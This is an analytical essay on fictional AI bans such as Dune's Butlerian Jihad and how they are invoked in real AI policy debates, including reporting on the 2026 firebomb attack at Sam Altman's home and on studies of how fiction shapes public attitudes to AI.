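In *Warhammer 40,000*, the fear of thinking machines has spread much further. The ban itself is fairly narrow. BoLS's *Warhammer 40K Loremasters* (2020) describes a decree by the Emperor, the Imperium's founder, against making or repairing machines that can think and act independently. This wouldn't stop anyone from designing better armour. Yet a contributor to the forum thread *Does the Imperium of Man develop new technology?* counts only one new model of armour in ten thousand years for the Space Marines, the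 Imperium's best soldiers. He suspects the authorities treat anyone who strays too far from the standard patterns as a traitor.

The tech-priests of the Adeptus Mechanicus also have a monopoly to protect. According to the Warhammer 40k Wiki, they control nearly all the Imperium's advanced technical knowledge, while the Imperium as a whole has little idea how its machines work. This ignorance makes building a machine look like a magical or religious act that only a priest should attempt. The Emperor accepted the arrangement at the start. Goonhammer's *The Will of the Omnissiah*, a summary of the official book on the priesthood, says he allied with the priests of Mars and let them go on worshipping their machine god.

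But much of the damage came before the Imperium existed. The website We Got This Covered says the war against the Men of Iron, humanity's rebellious machines, broke Earth's power and helped bring about a long collapse called the Age of Strife. Storms in the dimension that starships travel through then cut human worlds off from one another for thousands of years. A civilisation might spend millennia recovering old knowledge after this, with or without a ban on AI. The catastrophe itself is therefore a fifth possible cause of stagnation.

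The tech-priests search for their most precious relics, fragments of the Standard Template Constructs, which were ancient systems that supplied human colonists with designs for whatever they needed. Lexicanum's *Abominable Intelligence* includes the Standard Template Construct in its list of artificial intelligences. If that is right, the colonists had left much of their engineering to thinking machines, and their descendants revere designs that came from the kind of machine they forbid. The ban would then have prevented people from replacing machines they had come to depend on before it was imposed.

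The Imperium isn't completely still. In *Standard Template Constructs and the Mechanicus* (2009), a fan forum thread, one player asks how new kinds of armour can keep appearing if innovation is heresy. Another replies that the priests tinker a fair bit, and that the same battle tank differs from one factory world to the next. In *Innovation a fluff question* (2019), a contributor says that nearly every novel he has read about the priesthood contains a dispute between purists and people who want to expand knowledge. The inventor Belisarius Cawl has produced an improved kind of Space Marine, which some in the Imperium welcome and others call heresy. The company behind the game needs new miniatures to sell, so it could hardly allow ten thousand years with no new equipment.

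The Leagues of Votann, another faction in the game, use AI freely. Epic Games Store's *Warhammer 40000 Mechanicus 2 preview Leagues of Votann* quotes Tony Cross, a product manager at Kasedo Games, who expects this to make the tech-priests furious. The Leagues also don't answer to the tech-priests, so even if they turned out to be better inventors, it wouldn't be clear whether the Imperium's trouble was the ban or the priesthood.

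### Is feudalism the price of suppressing AI?

Krašovec (2024) does blame the ban. In *The World of Dune as an Alternate Future Without AI*, a chapter in a Belgrade collection on film and politics, he calls a society like the one in *Dune* "a likely or even necessary future outcome" of preventing intelligent machines.

Krašovec argues that competing companies adopt anything that makes them faster, whatever the dangers, so capitalism will always push towards more intelligent machines. A world without AI must therefore be a world without capitalism. He thinks this is why *Dune* has castes, dynasties and royal monopolies where we have classes, parties and competing firms. War becomes the main concern of politics and the main reason to invent anything. A company would invest the profits from spice to make more money, but the noble houses spend them on fighting one another. Other invention is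 directed at people themselves, through the training of the Mentats and the Bene Gesserit, which he compares to yoga.

He sees a parallel in ancient Greece. Slaves did the practical work there, so free men looked down on it and technology stalled, except in war, which was an honourable occupation.

The weakest step is the one from "no capitalism" to "feudalism". Krašovec himself writes that a world without AI would be "non- or post-capitalist", and many kinds of society fit that description without being feudal. The claim that capitalism can't survive such a ban is also doubtful. Many countries have outlawed child labour, which was profitable, and they still have competing companies, because a rule that binds every firm puts none of them at a disadvantage. Krašovec could answer that AI is worth far more than child labour, so somebody would always cheat. But that is a reason to expect the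 ban to fail, which would leave people with both capitalism and AI.

His definition of intelligence also weakens his argument. He counts a machine as intelligent only if it makes decisions that nobody programmed, so he regards ordinary computers as obedient slaves. A ban on AI in this sense would leave payroll systems, automated factories and stock exchanges running. The ban in *Dune* also covers ordinary computers, so even if Herbert had worked out its effects perfectly, they would be the effects of a much broader law.

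Krašovec and DiTommaso disagree about the empire's armies. Krašovec cites the ornithopter, an aircraft with flapping wings, and the hunter-seeker as products of military competition. These examples show that the empire has good weapons, but not that it keeps improving them. DiTommaso thinks the codification of technology is easiest to see in the military, where formal rules limit how the houses may fight. Greece isn't a very helpful parallel either, since its cities went through kings, tyrants, oligarchies and democracies while its technology was supposedly stuck.

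Herbert explained feudalism differently. According to a passage from O'Reilly that DiTommaso quotes, he thought it was a natural condition into which people fall, with some leading and others giving up the responsibility to decide for themselves. The rebels of the Jihad said something similar about machines. His explanation also fits the age of the Landsraad, because people who like to hand over their decisions could have had dukes and computers at the same time. There may also be a literary reason, as Kennedy notes that Herbert took a familiar structure from real history to keep his strange new orders plausible.

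An article in the New Statesman (2024) argues that modern societies probably could not rebuild a feudal civilisation because they lack the intellectual and cultural resources, and that today's intellectuals compare badly with medieval theologians. That may be true for the next few decades, but Herbert gave his empire thousands of years to develop those resources.

Krašovec thinks intelligent machines are more likely to find humans irrelevant and leave than to enslave them. Becky Chambers tells a similar story in her novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), where human society isn't feudal.

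### The robots who walked away

Chambers sets the story on Panga, a moon with a single continent. Centuries earlier, the robots in its factories had become conscious and laid down their tools. Publishers Weekly's review, *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, notes that they chose to retreat rather than live among humans as free citizens. Richardson (2025), in *Solarpunk Strategies*, quotes their farewell, in which they explain that they have only ever known things humans designed and want to observe the wilderness, which humans did not design. Humans agreed to let them go and never to seek them out.

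Panga doesn't quite meet the definition of a world that banned thinking machines, since the robots made the decision. But people had to decide how to live afterwards, and they gave up what they now call the Factory Age. Richardson stresses that humans achieved the recovery alone. They left half the continent to nature and built a City whose towers are partly made of fungus. *Feeling Solarpunk* (David, 2023) describes villages run by councils without leaders. Everyone has the necessities, and people use a digital currency mainly to thank one another.

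They have also kept their computers, and each person has a powerful one, small enough to carry and made to last a lifetime. Panga therefore shows a society without robots or heavy industry, but not how well people would live without computers. Gautam Bhatia, who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons, wonders how people who refuse to plunder their moon get the materials for these computers. In the sequel, *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022), one community rejects automation entirely because it thinks technology leads straight back to the Factory Age, which is roughly what the professor in *Erewhon* would have said.

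Chambers makes this life attractive partly by leaving out what might spoil it. She says little about medicine, though modern drugs and scanners need mines, laboratories and something very like a factory. A green utopia can include such details. Ernest Callenbach's *Ecotopia* (1975) covers universal health care, small local hospitals and even the defence system, according to Current Affairs' *How Solarpunk Fiction Defies Dystopian Doomerism* (2024).

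Panga's small population is also convenient. Half a continent is plenty for one City and scattered villages, but it might not be enough for ten times as many people. Panga must have limited its population somehow, and the method could matter a great deal to anyone who wanted a large family.

The most helpful assumption is that Panga has no rivals. No country across the sea has kept its factories, so nobody can outproduce or invade the people who gave theirs up. The robots could have become rivals, but they show no interest in competing, and one spent six years on a mountain watching a sapling grow. Lyz Peel, writing in Strange Horizons in 2026, points out that they could repair themselves forever but prefer to wear out. They build new robots from the parts of dead ones, and when no usable parts remain there will be no more robots.

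David adds that the novellas don't explain how Panga got there. The story begins long after the Transition, as its people call the change, so readers never meet anyone who lost a job or a hospital bed because of it. Bhatia finds the lack of coercion almost too easy and asks what Panga would do with a person whose discontent turned violent. Because of these gaps, Chambers can't tell us how likely Panga is, but they don't make it impossible. Her novella is still a counterexample to Krašovec's use of "necessary", unless someone can show that her world contradicts itself.

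### What has stopped, and where

| Society | New technology | Political change | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dune*, before Paul | Little, apart from Ix and the Tleilaxu | Almost none | No sign of improvement, and slavery continues |
| *Dune*, under Leto II | Some, mainly from Ix | None, because Leto prevents it | Long peace without freedom |
| *Dune*, after Leto's death | New navigation machines and artificial spice | Enormous | Famine at first, then very uneven |
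| *Warhammer 40,000* | Very little, and people have lost much of what they had | Little in the basic order, despite constant war | Terrible, with no sign of improvement |
| Panga | Probably slow | Little sign of any since the Transition | High, and perhaps no longer rising |

Inventions and political upheaval returned to Herbert's universe after Leto's death, but the people who starved didn't benefit from either. On Panga, all three kinds of progress may have slowed, and almost everyone is comfortable. Stagnant welfare is a problem if most people are miserable, but it is much less clear what is wrong with it if they already have what they want. SFWA's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2022) presents "does having more matter?" as the question of the series.

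Chambers's hero, Sibling Dex, is a monk who serves tea and listens to people's troubles. Dex is good at the job and lives in a thriving society, but is still dissatisfied. The robot Mosscap tells Dex that no animal needs a purpose and that it is enough to exist and marvel at the world, but Dex isn't entirely convinced.

Dex is free to leave, and nobody tries to stop them when they ride off into the protected wilderness. Duncan Idaho can leave too, but Leto's power extends to everywhere Duncan could go, and a peasant on Arrakis can't afford the fare. Chambers's people seem to keep their way of life largely because they like it, while Herbert's have no way to show whether they like theirs.

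## How did the Butlerian Jihad enter the dispute over real AI?

Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in an argument about real computers fourteen years before *Dune* came out. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture he gave in Manchester in 1951, he supposed that machines could learn to think. He said intellectuals would resist out of fear for their jobs, but the machines would soon outstrip human powers. They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

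Turing borrowed the prediction made by Butler's professor but ignored his proposal to destroy the machines before it came true. People who cite *Dune* today are mostly interested in that proposal.

### Calls for a jihad

Elon Musk recommended Herbert's novels on Twitter in 2014, years before he started an AI company. He wrote that Herbert "advocates placing limits on machine intelligence" (quoted in James Pethokoukis, *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, 2026). Some of Herbert's characters advocate such limits, but Herbert himself wrote a cheerful guide to home computers.

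On 30 June 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published an essay, "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI", whose subtitle suggested banning AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids". People who object to breeding a half-human creature usually do so without first asking how useful it would be. Hoel wanted people to react the same way to strong AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence, so his case didn't depend on how likely such a machine was to kill anyone.

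Hoel's proposal was much milder than a jihad. A company that wanted to build an AI would have to show that the system was specialised, couldn't pass certain general tests and wasn't conscious in the way humans are. In the comments on his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he accepted that nothing would stop weak AI, roughly what others call narrow AI. The commandment in *Dune* would forbid most weak AI too, as well as ordinary computers.

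Hoel thought governments could regulate strong AI because only the biggest technology companies had the computing power and expertise to build it. The ban on biological weapons also gave him hope, because he said no major state was developing them although any of them easily could. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after it signed the 1972 treaty banning them. A government also loses much less by giving up germ warfare than by giving up a machine able to do most kinds of work.

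The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied within weeks, in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* (2021). His best objection is that a company can only find out whether its system fails a test for general intelligence by running the test, and the system might pass. De Vries asks whether the company should then kill it. By that point, the kind of system the ban was meant to prevent already exists.

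De Vries is less convincing about self-driving cars, which he thinks could save at least 135,000 lives a year. A car's software is specialised, so Hoel's rule would probably allow it. He also expects countries such as North Korea to refuse any treaty and build strong AI themselves. Hoel's argument relies on the size of the companies, which partly answers this objection, but only while strong AI stays expensive.

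Two years later the journalist Michael Cuenco used the same name for a programme about jobs. In *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.* (2023), published in the magazine Compact, he complained that the European Union was relaxed about the threat to people's economic security in its planned AI law. He wanted governments to put livelihoods first. Pethokoukis quotes his hope for "a new class truce" among everyone who stood to lose from AI, and his demand that policymakers make preventing human-level AI an explicit objective. Cuenco also quotes an English parliamentarian's remark that nobody can demonstrate a preventable evil until it has happened, a view close to that of the professor in *Erewhon*.

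In *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, Settecase (2024) answered "Kind Of" and suggested that people might shun generative AI, which produces text and images. Anyone could join or leave such a boycott without waiting for a law.

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's house

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It set fire to an outside gate, and security staff put the fire out. Less than an hour later, a man appeared at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

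Moreno-Gama had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord, in a server run by PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that campaigns to slow AI down. The previous December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) credits the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt with finding the username.

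According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the accused man had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he carried a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he allegedly wrote in the same document that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example".

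He faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson. In April, his lawyer told reporters the case was "a property crime at best".

Moreno-Gama's lawyers also said he had been in an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

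On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyer said the defence wasn't seeking diversion for now, and that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date set for his preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

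PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group that had taken direct action against OpenAI in 2025, condemned the attack. Both said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI counted about 34 messages from him over two years and found no explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one message as "ambiguous". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley still accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

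The Discord name is weak evidence that *Dune* had anything to do with the attack. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes messages in which the suspect feared "the end of human intellectual dominance on the planet". That fear is closer to the professor's in *Erewhon* than to that of Herbert's Reverend Mother, who worried about people enslaving other people. He could have found it almost anywhere and taken only the name from Herbert. Before April, a moderator who saw the name would reasonably have assumed it belonged to a science fiction fan.

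### Did the Pope declare the Butlerian Jihad?

On 25 May, six weeks after the attack, Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Charles McBryde's *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (2026), Instagram and X users were soon announcing that the Pope had declared the Butlerian Jihad. The joke was still going in October, when a humour site for programmers posted a meme called *Pope Declares Butlerian Jihad* (2026).

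Catholic accounts describe the letter as an attempt to guide AI rather than abolish it. Word on Fire's *Pope Leo XIV’s First Encyclical* (2026) says that Leo sees both promises and dangers in the digital revolution. The Vatican department responsible for human development has a page about *Magnifica Humanitas* that presents human dignity as the criterion "to orient technical progress", which implies that the progress will continue. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the presentation, which would be surprising if the letter called for a ban on thinking machines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) shows the Pope greeting him.

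Leo is harsher about particular uses of AI. The newsletter Letters from Leo summed up his message as *Disarm AI* and listed autonomous weapons, layoffs and the power of algorithms over democracy among his targets. But even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would leave chatbots and medical software legal.

The people who hailed a jihad were partly right about the letter's spirit. According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, a reader's guide, Leo attacks transhumanism and posthumanism, philosophies whose supporters hope technology will carry people beyond ordinary human limits. The Jihad's slogan, "Man may not be replaced", would suit that part well. By the guide's estimate, the letter takes two or three hours to read, so some of the people who greeted it quickly had probably only read about it.

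### Three writers who don't want a jihad

McBryde published his essay three days after the encyclical. He had expected the Butlerian Jihad to become political vocabulary and then turn violent, and he winced when he read about the Discord name. He thinks people on the left who use the phrase as an anti-AI slogan make a fundamentalist's mistake by quoting one commandment out of context. For context, he cites Odrade's remark about the mob and the Reverend Mother's stake in the society that followed. McBryde concludes that the Jihad was a war on "technocracy, not technology", and that nobody should take it as permission for vigilante violence.

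McBryde is right that Herbert distrusted the rebels, but he goes too far in saying they never targeted the tools, since they banned those too. If, as he argues, the real enemy is the people who own AI, then a follower with a firebomb has more reason to attack an executive's house than a data centre. McBryde plainly doesn't want that, and his rejection of violence rules it out, but his account of whom the Jihad was against does not.

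James Poulos, an editor at the conservative outlet Blaze Media, strongly opposes a real Butlerian Jihad on Christian grounds. Readers of his book *Human Forever* (2021) kept asking him when it would start, and he answers them in *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* He says that over the past five hundred years, Western wars fought in the belief that a sacred end justified any means have killed millions and produced ever more powerful weapons. He also doubts that a fictional war in a universe without Christ can give Christians spiritual guidance. He would rather people freely pressed the "off" button, out of love for their own humanity.

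Poulos counts airstrikes on data centres among the current "jihad-like options". He seems to mean Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an international treaty against powerful AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2023). Yudkowsky was describing governments enforcing an agreement, which is very different from one man with a bottle of petrol. Such an airstrike could still start a war, so Poulos's worry about sacred ends applies to it.

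The off button is the weakest part of his proposal, because a person can stop using a chatbot but a worker can't turn off one that his employer has replaced him with.

Three writers who cite the Jihad rely on different versions of it. Poulos says its most important detail is probably that humanity had to destroy its own home planet with nuclear weapons to beat the machines. That detail comes from the prequels and conflicts with Frank Herbert's account, in which religious delegates meet on Earth after the war. Another article on the same site, *What 'Dune' teaches us about human achievement and the dangers of AI*, is more favorable to the Jihad and says that a machine set it off by decreeing an abortion, a story from *The Dune Encyclopedia*. McBryde, who scorns Brian Herbert's books, relies on the Reverend Mother's line about "other men with machines".

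Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter called Faster, Please!, thinks *Dune* is the wrong story for the United States in 2026, though he doesn't dispute anyone's reading of Herbert. He proposes Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels instead. In them, Hari Seldon uses a mathematical science of mass behaviour to foresee a series of crises during the fall of a galactic empire. Each crisis looks fatal, but larger forces are already leading towards recovery, and the main danger is that frightened people will do something rash. Pethokoukis sees the country's two decades of slow growth as such a crisis. When an economy hardly grows, people conclude that somebody else's gain must be their loss, and he expects AI to help by speeding up growth.

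Asimov's fiction doesn't support his case well. Seldon's followers can be patient because Seldon has calculated how things will turn out, and nobody has done that for AI. Even Seldon's calculations fail in *Foundation and Empire* (1952), when a mutant called the Mule, who can control people's emotions, conquers the Foundation. Seldon could predict crowds but not a single being with powers no human had ever had, and people who fear superintelligence are afraid of something very similar.

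His economic argument doesn't depend on Asimov, but it is a weaker case against a ban than he seems to think. He says AI could speed up growth even without progress towards superhuman minds. If so, a country could ban superintelligence and still get much of the growth he wants.

### What the name adds, and what it leaves out

More people are likely to hear of the Jihad when *Dune: Part Three* opens later this month. In June, Villar's *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (2026) connected the film's teaser with the debate over AI. On 4 December, the entertainment site Looper published Jaron Pak's *Mentats Explained* (2026), on why *Dune* has no computers. Villeneuve's first two films never mention the Jihad, so many viewers will know it only from articles like these.

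The name lets people who want to restrict AI quickly remind anyone who knows the *Dune* books of a civilisation that refused thinking machines and still travels between the stars. People often talk as if advanced AI were bound to arrive. A novel can't show that refusing it would work, but it can make refusal easier to imagine.

The name also makes AI a moral question. One reader of Hoel's essay wrote that he had never imagined a moral case against AI, as opposed to one that weighs harms and benefits, and thought society might support it more readily. The drawback is that people don't bargain over holy wars, and Tetlock's hospital experiment suggests they may distrust anyone who tries.

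The word "jihad" also complicates the dispute by bringing in Islam. Poulos spends part of his article criticising Islam, which has nothing to do with AI policy. Other writers take the phrase more seriously because of its Islamic connection. *A Butlerian Hauntology* (2025), an article in the journal ReOrient, traces the origins of Herbert's idea and examines whether it could inspire an "Islamicate" response to AI, one that draws on the culture of the Muslim world.

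People often use the phrase as a joke, and it can be hard to tell when they are serious. The Mary Sue describes an argument over a post whose author had apparently relied on a machine to interpret Herbert's warning against letting machines think. One user hoped it was satire and added, "We need the Butlerian Jihad — now." The critic Émile P. Torres, quoted by Pethokoukis, predicts crowds in the streets fighting a "posthuman elite" in a "bloody-if-need-be Butlerian jihad". Someone who talks like this may be joking, predicting or recruiting, and readers have had more reason to care about the difference since April.

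The name also doesn't specify what the ban would cover. Hoel wanted to ban strong AI, Cuenco wanted to ban human-level AI, and Settecase's readers might shun today's image generators. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, applies only to superintelligence. Pethokoukis writes that the great prohibition of *Dune* has reached Washington, but the bill is much closer to the cap on AI growth in *Neuromancer*.

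People who use the name also disagree about how long a ban should last. The bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence, according to the summary that Pethokoukis quotes. But *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (CounterVortex, 2026), which introduces a podcast that welcomes the protests against AI, describes Sanders as calling for a "pause". One of Hoel's readers wanted a pause of a few centuries. PauseAI also wants a pause rather than a permanent ban, although Moreno-Gama used the name of a permanent ban when he posted on its server.

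Hoel would leave decisions about AI to regulators, Sanders and Casar to Congress, and Settecase to each user. Torres expects crowds to decide. In Herbert's appendix, the masses destroy the machines, and religious leaders write the rules afterwards. Anyone who wants a legislature to debate and vote on a ban wants the rules to come first.

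## Do such stories change what people think about restricting AI?

Writers who invoke the Butlerian Jihad seem to expect the story to affect how readers think about real AI, and people who complain that *The Terminator* has frightened the public assume that fiction has a similar power. But fiction could supply people's picture of AI without changing their attitudes, and a change in attitudes need not lead to a change in law. There is good evidence that fiction supplies part of the picture, mixed evidence that it changes attitudes, and little beyond anecdotes to suggest that it changes policy.

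### Where people get their picture of AI

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Asked where they had learned about AI, 40% mentioned films or television shows, behind only social media (45%) and television reports (42%). Just 13% mentioned products they had used themselves. One American wondered whether anybody else watched films or read science fiction, where AI "ALWAYS ends badly". People could give several answers, so someone who mentioned films may still have learned more from the news.

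Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, asked 1,078 people in Britain about eight common ideas of what AI might do: four hopes, such as an easier daily life, and four matching fears. The idea that AI might make computers more powerful than people was familiar to 44%, and 45% found it worrying. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. More people (55%) were familiar with the fear that people will rely too much on machines and lose their jobs to them.

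The survey asked only whether people had met each idea "in the media or in conversation", so the answers don't separate fiction from newspaper headlines, and both are full of machine uprisings. When 622 of the respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say this is too few to draw conclusions from.

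Fiction comes up far more often when people have time to talk. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

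Few of the students treated the films as forecasts. They typically thought a film exaggerated a real problem, and many put anything like a machine takeover one or two centuries away. The films gave them a detailed bad future that they could describe in a word or two, such as "like the Matrix". They had much more trouble describing a good future, and often described the present with better household gadgets. A few had become more optimistic about AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

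The students in the later group relied less on films, since many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a British survey of 2,911 adults, also suggests that people now get ideas about AI from sources other than films. According to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, from the same project, people who describe AI in their own words talk about brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The monsters may come from films, but the fakes more likely come from the news or people's own phones.

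All eight ideas in *Scary Robots* assume that society will build the machines rather than ban them. The worst futures that the students in Budapest described were uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world where people are not needed. In the British survey, 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some of them thought it would go ahead whatever anyone did. A novel about a society that refused thinking machines might weaken that belief without making anyone more afraid, and a survey about scary robots would not measure that change.

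### Killer robots

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave theorize that people turn stories into "synthetic experiences", which then affect how they understand the world and behave in politics. In a passage that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) quotes, they reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts.

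Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects people's views of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They published the experiment in 2018 and describe it on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons, calling them "killer robots" for only some of them. They also gave everyone a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, and the other half afterwards.

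Neither the name nor the order of the questions made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had just answered the film questions. But this was true only of the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

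Young and Carpenter didn't assign people to watch the films, so the link between watching them and opposing the weapons may not be causal. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines are the villains. Fans may also read more about military technology and have come to dislike autonomous weapons because of what they read. In other surveys, by contrast, people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI and gene editing.

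The order of the questions is better evidence because the researchers randomized it. A reminder of the films seems to have strengthened the fans' opposition, at least for a few minutes. But the fans were a small part of the sample, and chance differences are more likely in small groups.

A film can also make people more comfortable with robots. Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film then understood more clearly what humanoid robots are. This clearer understanding was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves, which suggests acceptance more than fear. The effect of a film about thinking machines may therefore depend heavily on the film.

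### Tyrants and rebels

The strongest evidence that fiction can change a political attitude comes from stories without thinking machines. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction in which ordinary people rebel against a cruel elite. They assigned the stories at random, so the results don't depend on which films fans choose for themselves.

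The first experiment involved 272 American adults. Some read an extract from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, some did the same with *Divergent*, and the rest saw neither until they had answered the questions. Everyone rated various actions against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). The average rating for armed rebellion was 13 among people who had seen neither, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*.

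The other two experiments, with college-age people, tested rival explanations. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no tyrant, produced no significant change, so on-screen violence alone doesn't seem to be enough. Real news about protests in Thailand, including footage of police using tear gas, also had little effect.

The results are less solid than they first appear. In an article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe increases of seven to eight percentage points. These are approximate changes in the average position of the slider, not in the share of people who accepted violence, and the average stayed in the lowest third of the scale even after *The Hunger Games*. In the third experiment, the rating for armed rebellion was 29 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 among people who had seen nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and Paris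 also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to find one.

In the study's appendix, people who already knew *The Hunger Games* before the study rated violent action about eight points higher than people who didn't, which is roughly the effect of assigning someone the story at random. This link need not be causal. The story's effect may last for years, but people who sympathise with rebels may also be more likely to pick up a book about them.

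These experiments measured sympathy for a revolt rather than support for a law, so they are more relevant to the Butlerian Jihad than to the ban that followed it. Jones and Paris think dystopian fiction by itself is very unlikely to make people go out and break things, which is a reason not to apply the experiments to the April attack on Sam Altman's house.

### Newer experiments

All of these experiments are older than ChatGPT, and people's attitudes to AI may have been easier to shift when few had used it. Researchers have since mostly tested short texts instead of films or novels. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a study that compared different accounts of what AI might do. The most compelling was an invented story about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. But people can find a story compelling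 without changing their opinions.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a story can change a political attitude. Some participants worked with an AI program to write a story about a distant policy risk, some read a story by an expert, and others did a placebo task. Writing a story made the risk feel closer in both of the paper's studies. In one study, the differences in policy attitudes between groups were small enough to be chance, both among people who liked AI and among people who didn't. In the other, the writers' policy attitudes differed from the other groups' by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a single session.

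Reading a novel is more like reading the expert's story than writing one, since readers don't decide what happens, and the expert's story had less effect. In the study with the large effects, participants who liked AI moved 0.58 standard deviations more if they wrote a story than if they read the expert's, and 0.62 more than if they did the placebo task. For these people, the expert's story worked hardly any better than the placebo. It may have had more effect on people who disliked AI, but that group's results are less precise. The study wasn't about banning AI, so it can't show whether a ban is easier or harder to convey in a story.

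### Two presidents at Camp David

*WarGames* is the best-known example of a film about a dangerous computer affecting policy. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

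Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film led Reagan to ask the question and that his question led to a review. But the directive might have been issued without the film. Computer scientists had been warning about intruders since the 1960s, and the film's writers had consulted one of them, Willis Ware, while working on the script. The film may have mattered mainly because it brought Ware's warning to Reagan, who would not have read Ware's papers.

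The directive also dealt with only half of the film's plot, because it was meant to keep out spies and intruders and put no limit on how intelligent a military computer could become. Reagan's Defense Department had already started a large programme in 1983 to develop machine intelligence for the armed forces.

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023 with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. On 30 October that year, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

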